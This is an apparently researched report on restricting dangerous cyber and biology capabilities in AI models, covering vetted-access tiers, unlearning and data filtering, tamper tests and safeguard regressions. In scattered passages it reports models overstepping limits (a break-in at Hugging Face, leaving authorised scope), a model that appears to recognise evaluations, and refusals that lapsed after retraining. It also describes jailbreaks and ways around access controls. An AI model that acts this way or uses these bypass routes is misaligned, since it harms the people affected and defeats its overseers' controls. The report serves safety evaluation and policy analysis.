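For GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue removes the system-level safeguards, but the model itself has also learned to refuse these requests. Removing the classifiers therefore changed almost nothing, and OpenAI had to train a separate model to raise compliance from 2% to 95%. These are OpenAI's own figures for requests it chose itself, and they measure whether a model complied, not how good its work was. Blue probably helps more with everyday defence than with these requests. Still, The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, and the figures make that complaint easier to understand. An attacker can download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails.

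OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so its approved users get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. OpenAI attaches stricter conditions to it, including extra identity and account checks and more frequent check-ins with the company when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

Customers in both tiers may work only on systems they own or have explicit authority to test, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards even under Red. For approved users, Daybreak is off by default in OpenAI's coding app, so the standard refusals apply unless someone switches it on. This reduces the chance that an employee uses the more permissive setting for work that doesn't need it.

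### Impostors, stolen accounts and insiders

The most serious objection to controlled access is that the wrong people will get in. Qiaeru reports that a Discord group reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming conventions and using a contractor's access. If that account is right, the group got around the vetting without having to fool a reviewer. Anthropic has also concluded that state actors of concern regularly get past its access controls.

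Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a physical device needed to log in. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must connect from internet addresses on an approved list. These measures make a stolen password much less useful. But a hardware key might not stop a thief who copies the token that keeps an employee logged in, and the criminal group in Anthropic's misuse report stole tokens of this kind.

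Insiders are harder to screen out. A trained scientist at a respected laboratory would pass every identity check, and checks of an applicant's purpose depend largely on what the applicant writes. Such a person also needs less help from a model than a novice does. Monitoring is the main protection left, and it works better in cybersecurity than in biology. A security team can show written permission to test a particular network, so an attack on any other network is suspicious. Biology often has no equivalent boundary, because the same experiment can be part of a legitimate project or a harmful one.

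Some customers want "zero data retention", meaning the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Approval for Rosalind or Daybreak doesn't automatically include it. GPT-6 Cyber customers who have it must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing, presumably so that some safety checks can still run. Drug companies have good reason to protect unpublished research, but without stored conversations an investigator would struggle to find out what a compromised account had been used for. Closing the account, which can be done within minutes, doesn't remove what the user has already learned.

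Vetting users also doesn't prevent a model from misbehaving on its own. No malicious customer was involved when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI included a simulation of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training and added monitoring for rule-breaking. Its general models show some signs of improvement. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But approved users run models with fewer safeguards, so a mistake by one of those models could do more damage.

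On balance, these weaknesses are a reason to relax only the refusals that a customer's work requires, but not a strong reason to abandon controlled access. An attacker who has to steal an account or make up a fake laboratory needs more time and runs more risk than one who can just sign up.

### Who gets left out

Rules that keep out impostors also keep out honest people with few resources. A large drug company already has compliance staff and a security department. Amgen and Moderna were among the first Rosalind customers. A five-person laboratory might have to create a safety role and write several new policies before applying.

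Access also depends on location. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that the April launch was limited to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), but its plan for academic laboratories still covers only US universities. An American professor whose university has no business agreement can apply through that plan, while a professor in Nairobi or Warsaw would normally need to go through an institution that has one.

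Rosalind Biodefense partly fills this gap. It accepts applicants from any country and, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, welcomes academics, non-profits and small companies. However, it supports defensive projects with a clear public benefit, so it wouldn't help a small foreign laboratory that studies, say, ordinary plant viruses. Applicants also have to explain their biosecurity measures and access controls, which a new group may not have.

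Independent security researchers face a similar limit. In August, OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, individuals could apply only for Blue, with a few existing exceptions. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which would help a small team pay for the service but wouldn't make it eligible for Red.

These exclusions could also make the restriction less effective. RUSI warns that if the United States controls who may use the best models, other countries will rely more on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, or build their own. American companies can't monitor someone who moves to an open-weight model. The argument is stronger for cyber, where RUSI says open models are catching up with the leading systems, although it thinks closed models are still better at the hardest exploitation work.

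### When the company chooses its own beneficiaries

Access to a model that competitors can't use is valuable, and the company selling the model decides who gets it. That company could favour large customers or business partners without saying so. OpenAI assesses Daybreak applicants partly on their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that could fit almost any well-connected firm. OpenAI also says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval, but this is hard for an outsider to verify.

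Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects to companies making such decisions at all. According to Vesti.bg, he compares this to a factory deciding how much poison it may put in drinking water. OpenAI replies that trusted access lets it give verified users more capable systems sooner. That is a good reason to have approved users, but it doesn't establish who should approve them.

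RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, such as vetting experts and controlling their working environment. It is more concerned about who sets the tiers, whether the criteria are public, and what applicants can do if they are refused. OpenAI has published general criteria for both programmes, but rejected applicants have little recourse. For Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI tells them that it receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback, though they may revise and resubmit. A scientist may therefore never learn whether OpenAI doubted the project, the laboratory's security or the applicant's identity.

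RUSI wants the industry to develop shared standards for access. For example, an independent body could accredit laboratories and security teams, and several AI companies could accept its decisions. A small laboratory would then have to prove itself only once instead of applying to every company, and a rejected applicant could appeal to a body that doesn't sell AI models. But one mistaken approval or stolen credential might give the wrong person access to the restricted capability in several companies' models at once. Each company would still need to monitor its own users and keep the power to suspend accounts.

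## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a model for good?

Controlled access protects a restricted capability only while the company keeps the weights private. GPT-6 Astra already contains the biology knowledge that OpenAI reserves for approved users, so anyone who stole the weights could try to train the refusals away. A model that had never learned the dangerous material, or had truly forgotten it, would be safer to sell and less dangerous if someone stole it.

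Developers can make a model refuse to share dangerous knowledge, try to remove that knowledge after training through unlearning, or filter dangerous documents out of the training data so the model never learns from them. Filtering is the least flexible option because developers have to decide what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training.

All three can produce the same low test score, so an auditor needs other ways to find out whether the knowledge is gone.

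### How RMU scrambles an answer

The paper that introduced the WMDP questions on dangerous knowledge also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). When a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. RMU changes the activations at one chosen layer, using a "forget" set of dangerous texts and a "retain" set of harmless ones.

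Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. *LLM Unlearning* gives the loss for RMU as a sum of two terms:

L = ‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

In the forget term, h(x_F) stands for the activations that a dangerous text produces in the model being trained. The vector u is a random direction of length one, chosen once before training, and c sets how far to push the activations in that direction. The term shrinks as the activations for dangerous texts get closer to c·u, a vector unrelated to the texts' content.

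The retain term measures how far training has moved the model's activations for a harmless text, h(x_R), from those of a frozen copy of the original model, h₀(x_R). The coefficient α sets the term's weight in the loss.

To see how the terms trade off, suppose a layer had only two activations and c·u was the point (6, 8). A virology passage starts at (1, 2), so its forget term is 5² + 6² = 61. A change to the weights moves it to (5, 7), which cuts the term to 2, but also moves a history passage from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1). If α is 100, the history passage's shift adds 100 × 0.5² = 25, and the total falls from 61 to 27. If α is 1,000, the shift adds 250 and the total rises to 252, so training has to find a change that moves the history passage less.

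After RMU training, the later layers get roughly the same large, meaningless vector for every virology question, so they can't work out an answer. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the activations as "scrambled", and its title states the main criticism of the method. The loss doesn't require training to find where the model stores a fact and erase it, so the fact may still be in the weights even though the model can't retrieve it.

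Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, first tested CUT, a method closely related to RMU. CUT takes its direction from the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at [subject]" and "You are an expert at [subject]", rather than choosing one at random as RMU does. They updated only three neighbouring layers. The table gives accuracy before and after CUT on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

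| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi, 34 billion parameters | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The team also tested the model on 122 biology questions it had judged too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on those fell by a similar amount, so the effect wasn't limited to the published questions. The team didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because it was unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

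More recent methods mostly change how strongly RMU pushes on a model's activations and which features it pushes on. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant, AdapRMU, that sets c according to the size of the activations instead of fixing it in advance. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU pushes on all features alike, including ones that harmless knowledge also uses, and proposes a version that pushes only on selected features. Both methods still work by misdirecting the activations of a trained model, so the same doubt applies to them.

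### What a low score can hide

*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) shows that a forgetting score can be badly misleading. The researchers used reinforcement learning with different rewards to train small models to forget particular real-world topics. One reward favoured answers that avoided a list of telltale words, and another favoured refusals.

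On a model with 3 billion parameters, the word-avoiding reward reduced the benchmark's measure of target knowledge by 0.316, and the refusal reward reduced it by 0.261. The word-avoiding model seemed to have forgotten more by this measure, but on new questions it leaked the target information in about a third of its answers, while the refusing model leaked nothing. (These are medians over ten topics.) The refusing model had refused or avoided every question, so an auditor still wouldn't know whether it had lost the knowledge.

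An auditor can check for knowledge that a model doesn't reveal in its answers by training a *probe*, a small classifier, on the model's activations. If the probe can identify the right answer from the activations, the model still contains the information, even if it doesn't give that answer. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. After CUT, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one biology prompt and one cyber prompt. The search jailbroke the original Yi model within 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

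These results are encouraging, but they cover only two prompts and one simple kind of probe. The team acknowledged that CUT doesn't stop someone who has the model's weights from teaching it the material again.

### Measuring what is left

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the model before and after unlearning. They ask how well each version's activations reveal whether a text belonged to the forget set. Call that yes-or-no fact Y, the original model's activations B and the unlearned model's activations U. The information that B carries about Y has two parts:

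information in B about Y = part found only in B + part shared by B and U

Knowledge found only in B is *unlearned knowledge*, which the procedure removed. Knowledge found in both models is *residual knowledge*, which survived. Goel and colleagues estimate residual knowledge by training a classifier on each model's activations and requiring the two classifiers to make the same predictions. They measure it in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

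The table shows their results for a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. The forgetting score measures how closely the model's behaviour matches that of a model trained without the forgotten data.

| Method | Forgetting score | Removed (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
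| Retrained without the data | 1.00 | | 0.002 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training so that the model becomes less likely to produce the text it is meant to forget. NPO and SimNPO train the model to avoid the answers it is meant to forget. SimNPO and RMU have almost the same forgetting score, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much knowledge in the model. The score is even more misleading on Google's Gemma, where NPO scores better than RMU (0.73 versus 0.56) but leaves more knowledge behind (0.23 bits versus 0.07).

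RMU looks good by this measure, although it still leaves 40 times as much knowledge as retraining does. Every method started from the same model, so by the equation above, removed and residual knowledge should add up to the same total in every row. Instead, the totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, so the estimates must contain a fair amount of error, and the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact figures. The technique also gives only a lower bound on residual knowledge, so a high figure is a good reason to reject an unlearned model, but a low one doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

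The test sets covered invented authors, BBC news articles and material about Harry Potter, and none contained weapons knowledge. The method might need some redesign for virology. The retrained model scores near zero because a model that has never read about either of two invented authors has little basis for telling them apart. But a model that had never studied dangerous viruses could still tell a virology paper from an ordinary encyclopedia article by its vocabulary, so an auditor would have to compare the papers the model was meant to forget with very similar harmless ones.

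The measure helps predict what an attacker could recover. Models with more residual knowledge were easier to attack through further training, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71 for the three model families. Residual knowledge therefore accounts for at most about half of the variation in how well the attacks worked, so an auditor who has the weights should also try the attacks directly.

### Leaving the documents out

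The strongest published case for filtering training data is an experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in what the researchers had removed from the text, so they could trace differences in knowledge to the filter.

The filter starts with a list of technical terms, which a language model extracted from biology papers in the WMDP forget set. Most documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept. The strong filter removes all the others, about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of those in a shorter final stage that uses more high-quality and specialised text. The weak filter does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it sends flagged documents to a classifier and keeps those classified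 as harmless, so it removes about 5% of that stage's documents. Even the most thorough use of the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

WMDP's biology questions are easy to game, since a model that always chose the longest option would get 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without ever showing it the options together.

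| Training data | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on both biology tests. The filtered models score close to that when they can't compare the answer options, which suggests that they know very little of the material. Their higher multiple-choice scores may come from general test-taking tricks that filtering didn't remove. Filtering hardly changed their general knowledge.

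O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology by adding rewritten versions of the dangerous papers to the final training stage. Contrary to their expectations, this gave no better protection than leaving the papers out. It often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even the false documents taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

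In a *tamper test*, an auditor acts as an attacker who has the model's weights and tries to restore removed knowledge or disable safeguards by training the model further or changing its internals. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the 24,453 papers of the WMDP forget set in two passes. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or 17 hours on two high-end processors.

For comparison, the unfiltered model was given *circuit breaking*, a post-training method similar in spirit to RMU. It pushes the model's activations for dangerous text away from their original directions. Before the attack, circuit breaking did as well as filtering on most tests, and slightly better on multiple choice. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times longer than existing post-training safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

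A second test retrained the models on only Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change. General encyclopedia text is very unlikely to have taught the missing virology, so the model with circuit breaking must still have had most of it. Retraining on harmless text is therefore a useful check for any unlearning method, because if the knowledge comes back without being taught, the method had only hidden it.

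Ten thousand training steps is still not a lot. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material is harder to get, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Needing such material might stop a novice, but it seems much less likely to stop a state laboratory, which has its own experts and can collect published papers. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025), Casper says the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after more training. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it used one set of papers and a limited amount of training.

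Filtering training data also seems to work better for keeping out facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique, but can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost any text.

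### Does filtering work on the largest models?

O'Brien and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version at the ICLR conference in 2026, still with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Those models handle only text and were not trained as chatbots. When their training data is not filtered, they score about 50% on the public WMDP biology test, and GPT-6 Astra does far better on WMDP. Several leading developers have said they filter dangerous content from their training data, but as of the 2025 paper, none had explained exactly what it removed or how it checked the result. No comparable experiment on a frontier model seems to have appeared since.

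Filtering may work less well at that scale. A stronger model may be able to infer a missing fact from the ordinary biology it did learn, which a small model can't do. It may also need fewer examples to relearn the subject. And if a filter misses the same share of dangerous documents in a collection twenty times as large, the model trains on twenty times as many of them. On the other hand, a frontier developer can afford a much better classifier than the one in this experiment. Finding out which effects are larger would require training two large models that differ only in the filter, and the developer would be paying for one that is deliberately worse at biology.

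Published work on unlearning has a similar gap in the model sizes it covers. The 2026 studies by Goel and colleagues and by Balbastre and colleagues used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model in Li and colleagues' experiments had 34 billion.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Removing virology from a model makes it less useful to people who make vaccines. Li and colleagues found that CUT preserved most college-level biology and computer science, but greatly reduced scores on introductory virology and computer security. This was partly because their retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless biology papers, which would best protect neighbouring knowledge, but unlearning worked worse with those, apparently because training on them partly restored what the model was supposed to forget.

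In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far such damage spreads. They made 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics, and unlearned each set separately. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They also used a small quiz on the passages to check whether the model could still answer questions. The table shows the results for Llama under gradient ascent, the harshest of the three methods they tried.

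| Passages | Perplexity, average increase | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 5.20 times | 61.4% → 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.80 times | 57.9% → 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.42 times | 59.0% → 56.2% |

The damage is smaller for topics further from the forgotten one, but it doesn't disappear. Perplexity can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. It rose fivefold, but the model still answered more than half of the quiz questions about the material it was meant to forget. The other two methods caused much less damage, but also weaker forgetting.

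Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. They compare the damage to some other set of texts with the damage to the forget set:

damage ratio = log(increase on the other texts) ÷ log(increase on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means that the other texts were unaffected, and 1 means that they were affected as much as the target. The averages in the table give a ratio of about 0.8 for texts on the same topic and 0.5 for texts on other topics. A statistical model estimates the ratio from features of the two sets of texts, such as their length, vocabulary and similarity in meaning. The strongest single predictor is the distance between the sets on a numerical map of meaning, and more distant texts are affected less.

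This could save a developer a lot of wasted work. Before unlearning a group of virology papers, the developer could estimate the harm to vaccine research and try a narrower selection if the estimate was high. But it isn't clear how accurate the estimates are. The paper reports rank correlations of up to 0.93 between predicted and actual damage, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A separate comparison for Llama, described as using the same procedure, gives only 0.54 to 0.59. The study also didn't test RMU or any dangerous subject, so a developer would have to check the predictions on its own model before relying on them.

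### Handing the missing knowledge back

Even a model that has truly lost a fact can use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of the right paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could still read and reason about the facts they lacked. A model with web search can find the abstract without the user supplying it.

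Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model processes dangerous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with both protections resisted these questions and did better against several other attacks. But no combination of protections stopped an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the abstract, which anyone with the weights can do.

How much this matters depends on why attackers fail. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if it only repeats what a search turns up, since the attacker could search without it. That is right for simple facts, but most of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed despite having internet access, so finding a paper is only part of the difficulty. A model that can read ten papers, choose the relevant method and adapt it to the user's equipment might help a lot, even if it learned none of their contents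 in training. Filtering is therefore likely to protect best when the knowledge is unpublished or hard to find.

This weakness could be useful to a company that sells access through its own service. The company could train one model without the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted library only for approved users. A stolen copy of the weights would not include the library. The company would still need to vet users as carefully as before, but it would depend less on classifiers to keep the material from everyone else.

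### Models that nobody can recall

Removal matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once others have copies, the developer can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or close an account. EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the filtering experiment, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that refusals and input filters are plausible protection only when users have to go through an interface the developer monitors. Someone running the model at home can leave out the filter and train away the refusals.

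Examiners of a downloadable model therefore have to consider what the most capable likely attacker could turn it into, including with tools that don't exist yet. If users can reach the model only through an interface, examiners can test what a user would get from it today, and the developer can still tighten the safeguards after release.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Its researchers trained a copy of the larger version to stop refusing, then trained it further to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and gave the model web browsing. For cyber, they had it practise on hacking challenges in a coding environment. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated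 below its High threshold in both domains. In biology, they did slightly better than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI released the weights partly because of these results.

This is a much better release test than asking the original model dangerous questions, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods and computers. It also covered two of the weaknesses in the filtering experiment, since the biology version had both further training and web access. Its conclusion still depends on what counts as dangerous. o3 was among the models that made novices about four times as accurate on written biology tasks, so a model weaker than o3 could still help them. The result also applies only to the attack methods of 2025. People will get better at training the same weights and will connect them to better tools.

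Comparing a model only with those already available can also miss danger that builds up over several releases. If attackers can already download something equally good, one more release adds little danger. But if ten developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can correctly report that its model adds little, even though together they may have crossed a threshold that none would have crossed alone. An auditor can reduce this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed standard, as OpenAI did with its High threshold.

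The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that downloadable models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber. If that held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, models with similar hacking skills would be free to download between January and April 2027. The restrictions on Astra would then mostly have given defenders time to find and repair flaws, which is valuable only if defenders get access to Astra early enough to use that time. The estimate doesn't apply to biology, where different tests might give a different lag.

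Refusals offer little protection in the meantime. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported in September 2025 that the most secure DeepSeek model it had tested complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Newer open-weight models may refuse more, but that would mainly stop people who don't know how to retrain a model or find a copy that someone else has retrained.

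A developer with a promising model that it isn't sure is safe to release can first sell access through its own service. It can then watch what people try to do with the model and repeat the worst-case training as attack methods improve. If the results stay reassuring, it can publish the weights later. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait some months, and competitors may release theirs first, but the developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

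## What happens to a restriction when the developer retrains the model?

A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model or train it further. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra. It had to recheck the restrictions on each version, because training that improves a model in one respect can make it worse in another. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra improved on earlier models in some ways but fell short of OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done.

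### Ability and willingness can change separately

Post-training can change what a model can do, which requests it refuses, and how it behaves when someone tests it. For example, OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, trained it to find unknown flaws, combine exploits and refuse fewer risky requests.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
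|---|---|---|
| Sensitive cyber requests completed | 1.5% | 95% |
| Score on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws | 30.3% | 32.1% |

The first row comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. In the second row, Sol's score without safeguards comes from Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, and the other score comes from The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The model became about 63 times as likely to complete a sensitive request, while its exploit score rose by less than two points. An auditor who measured only skill would have concluded that the new model was nearly the same as the old one. OpenAI published the two ExploitGym scores months apart and may have used different set-ups, so the real gain in skill could be somewhat larger or smaller.

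GPT-6.2 Astra is much better than GPT-6 Astra at exploiting browser flaws, but it helps less with high-risk cyber work because OpenAI tightened the default restrictions. Infobae reports that it was also easier to jailbreak in early tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations, which makes the other changes harder to measure.

Dangerous abilities also spread to cheaper models. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's fast models to be classed as High. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 family then treated all three models as High in both cyber and biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. By GPT-6.2, the gap between the everyday model, Sol, and the flagship, Astra, had almost closed on one test. Sol ran code of its choosing in 50.5% of its attempts on recent browser flaws, compared with 53.5% for Astra. Sol costs developers a quarter as much, so restricting only the flagship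 would leave nearly the same ability available.

### SecureBio's three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

The best-documented case of retraining that damaged a safeguard is the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, on its DNA-screening task.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the first variants |
| 30 October | It delivers preliminary findings: with biological classifiers off, the model refused 2.1% of requests |
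| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated launch candidates |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report: the updated variant refused 100% with classifiers off |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio could tell that OpenAI had lost a safeguard because earlier models, even without classifiers, had refused every request on this task. Production safeguards blocked every request throughout.

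It isn't clear why the refusals disappeared. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewarded the model for finishing long tasks, which weakened its refusals in agent work more than in ordinary conversation. If so, other developers should expect the same problem, since they all train their models to finish long tasks.

The schedule left little time to fix a second failure. OpenAI took a week to supply the new variants, SecureBio had another week to test them, and the launch came four days later. If the updated variant had also failed, OpenAI would have had to delay the release or rely on classifiers alone.

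Frequent new variants also make it harder to know which variant was audited. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to several checkpoints and reported results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". Any later training could have changed the refusals again.

### What the repair proves

The second result shows that OpenAI could restore refusals on this task within about a week, and that an outside tester without a veto got a safeguard repaired before launch. The classifiers were already blocking the task for ordinary users, so the repair made no measurable difference to them and matters as a backup.

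It is much less certain whether the repair extends to other dangerous work. OpenAI knew which task the model had failed. If it trained the model on similar requests, the model may have learned to recognise that one kind of request without becoming more cautious in agent work generally. The model would score 100% on the same benchmark either way, so an examiner would need hazardous tasks that OpenAI hadn't seen, such as one where the dangerous step comes late in a long and otherwise harmless project.

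Even on the original task, a perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. If the benchmark had 100 independent requests, a model that complied 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all of them. Someone who kept trying would have an even chance of getting that model to comply within 23 attempts.

It is also unclear how firmly the model refuses. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) points out that four well-known biosecurity tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP, measure only what a model outputs or completes, and that none distinguishes a shallow refusal from a deep one. Roughly, a refusal is shallow if the model declines but most of the processing that would produce a harmful answer stays intact, so a small change could bring the answer back. The paper looks for shallow refusals with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts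 that are easier to interpret. To use this method, an outside auditor would need access to that internal activity, which SecureBio's tests didn't involve.

SecureBio also ran its BioTIER prompts and had its virologists question the variants directly. This evidence makes it less likely that the model was broadly unsafe. But both tests involved asking the model dangerous questions, whereas the failure had appeared when it had tools and a long task.

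### Weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Before GPT-6.2, OpenAI had spent months making its models harder to jailbreak. OpenAI says its improvements for GPT-5.6 were mainly outside the model, including classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, it worked more on the model's own refusals, which became much harder to get past in OpenAI's tests. It also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods (regression testing) and attacked it with newer automated tools.

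GPT-6.2 then lost some of that improvement, and OpenAI responded by adjusting what both models refuse. thezvi credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but thinks the adjustment solved only part of the problem.

He is probably right, because a model can refuse more kinds of request without its refusals becoming harder to bypass. The extra refusals stop an attacker who disguises a dangerous request as a slightly less dangerous one, but they may do nothing about a jailbreak that switches off refusals altogether. They also hinder honest users. OpenAI acknowledges that the new restrictions block some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber tasks.

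A developer can't assume that a new version will be as robust as the last one. OpenAI caught this loss because it measured jailbreak resistance again. Checking only whether the new model was more capable would not have revealed it.

### When a new audit is due

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, has the most explicit list of reasons to reassess a model. A company must update its safety report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, and serious incidents. If the company is making the change itself, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

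OpenAI's 2025 framework has no comparable timetable. It covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, and smaller updates and distilled models if their abilities increase unexpectedly. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, if those changes mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights.

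The rule about smaller updates is circular, because OpenAI has to test an update at least a little to discover an unexpected increase in ability. The rule works only if every update gets some routine check first.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind originally tried to avoid this with fixed thresholds. Before 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the *effective compute* of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Thresholds like these are easy to check but work poorly for post-training, because the kind of training that turned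 GPT-5.6 Sol into GPT-5.6-Cyber typically uses a tiny fraction of the original run's computing power.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it discusses how that model changes the last report's assessment. Regular reports catch gradual changes when no single update is large enough to trigger a review. However, OpenAI's models lost and regained a biological safeguard within two weeks. A periodic report could miss a lapse that short, so it can't replace a check on each version.

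Incidents can show that an earlier audit missed something, even if nobody has changed the model. The Insider reports that in late September OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months. It did so because of a series of incidents with its agents, rather than a score on a capability test. Training resumed in October with stronger protection and the models cut off from the internet.

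### Where a lighter check is enough

Developers update models too often to repeat every test. The EU code allows companies to run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at set points during a model's life. It also exempts a model from some duties, including outside evaluation, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed fully. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier model on light benchmarks of the relevant dangers, and must have no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or tools that would be likely to increase the risk.

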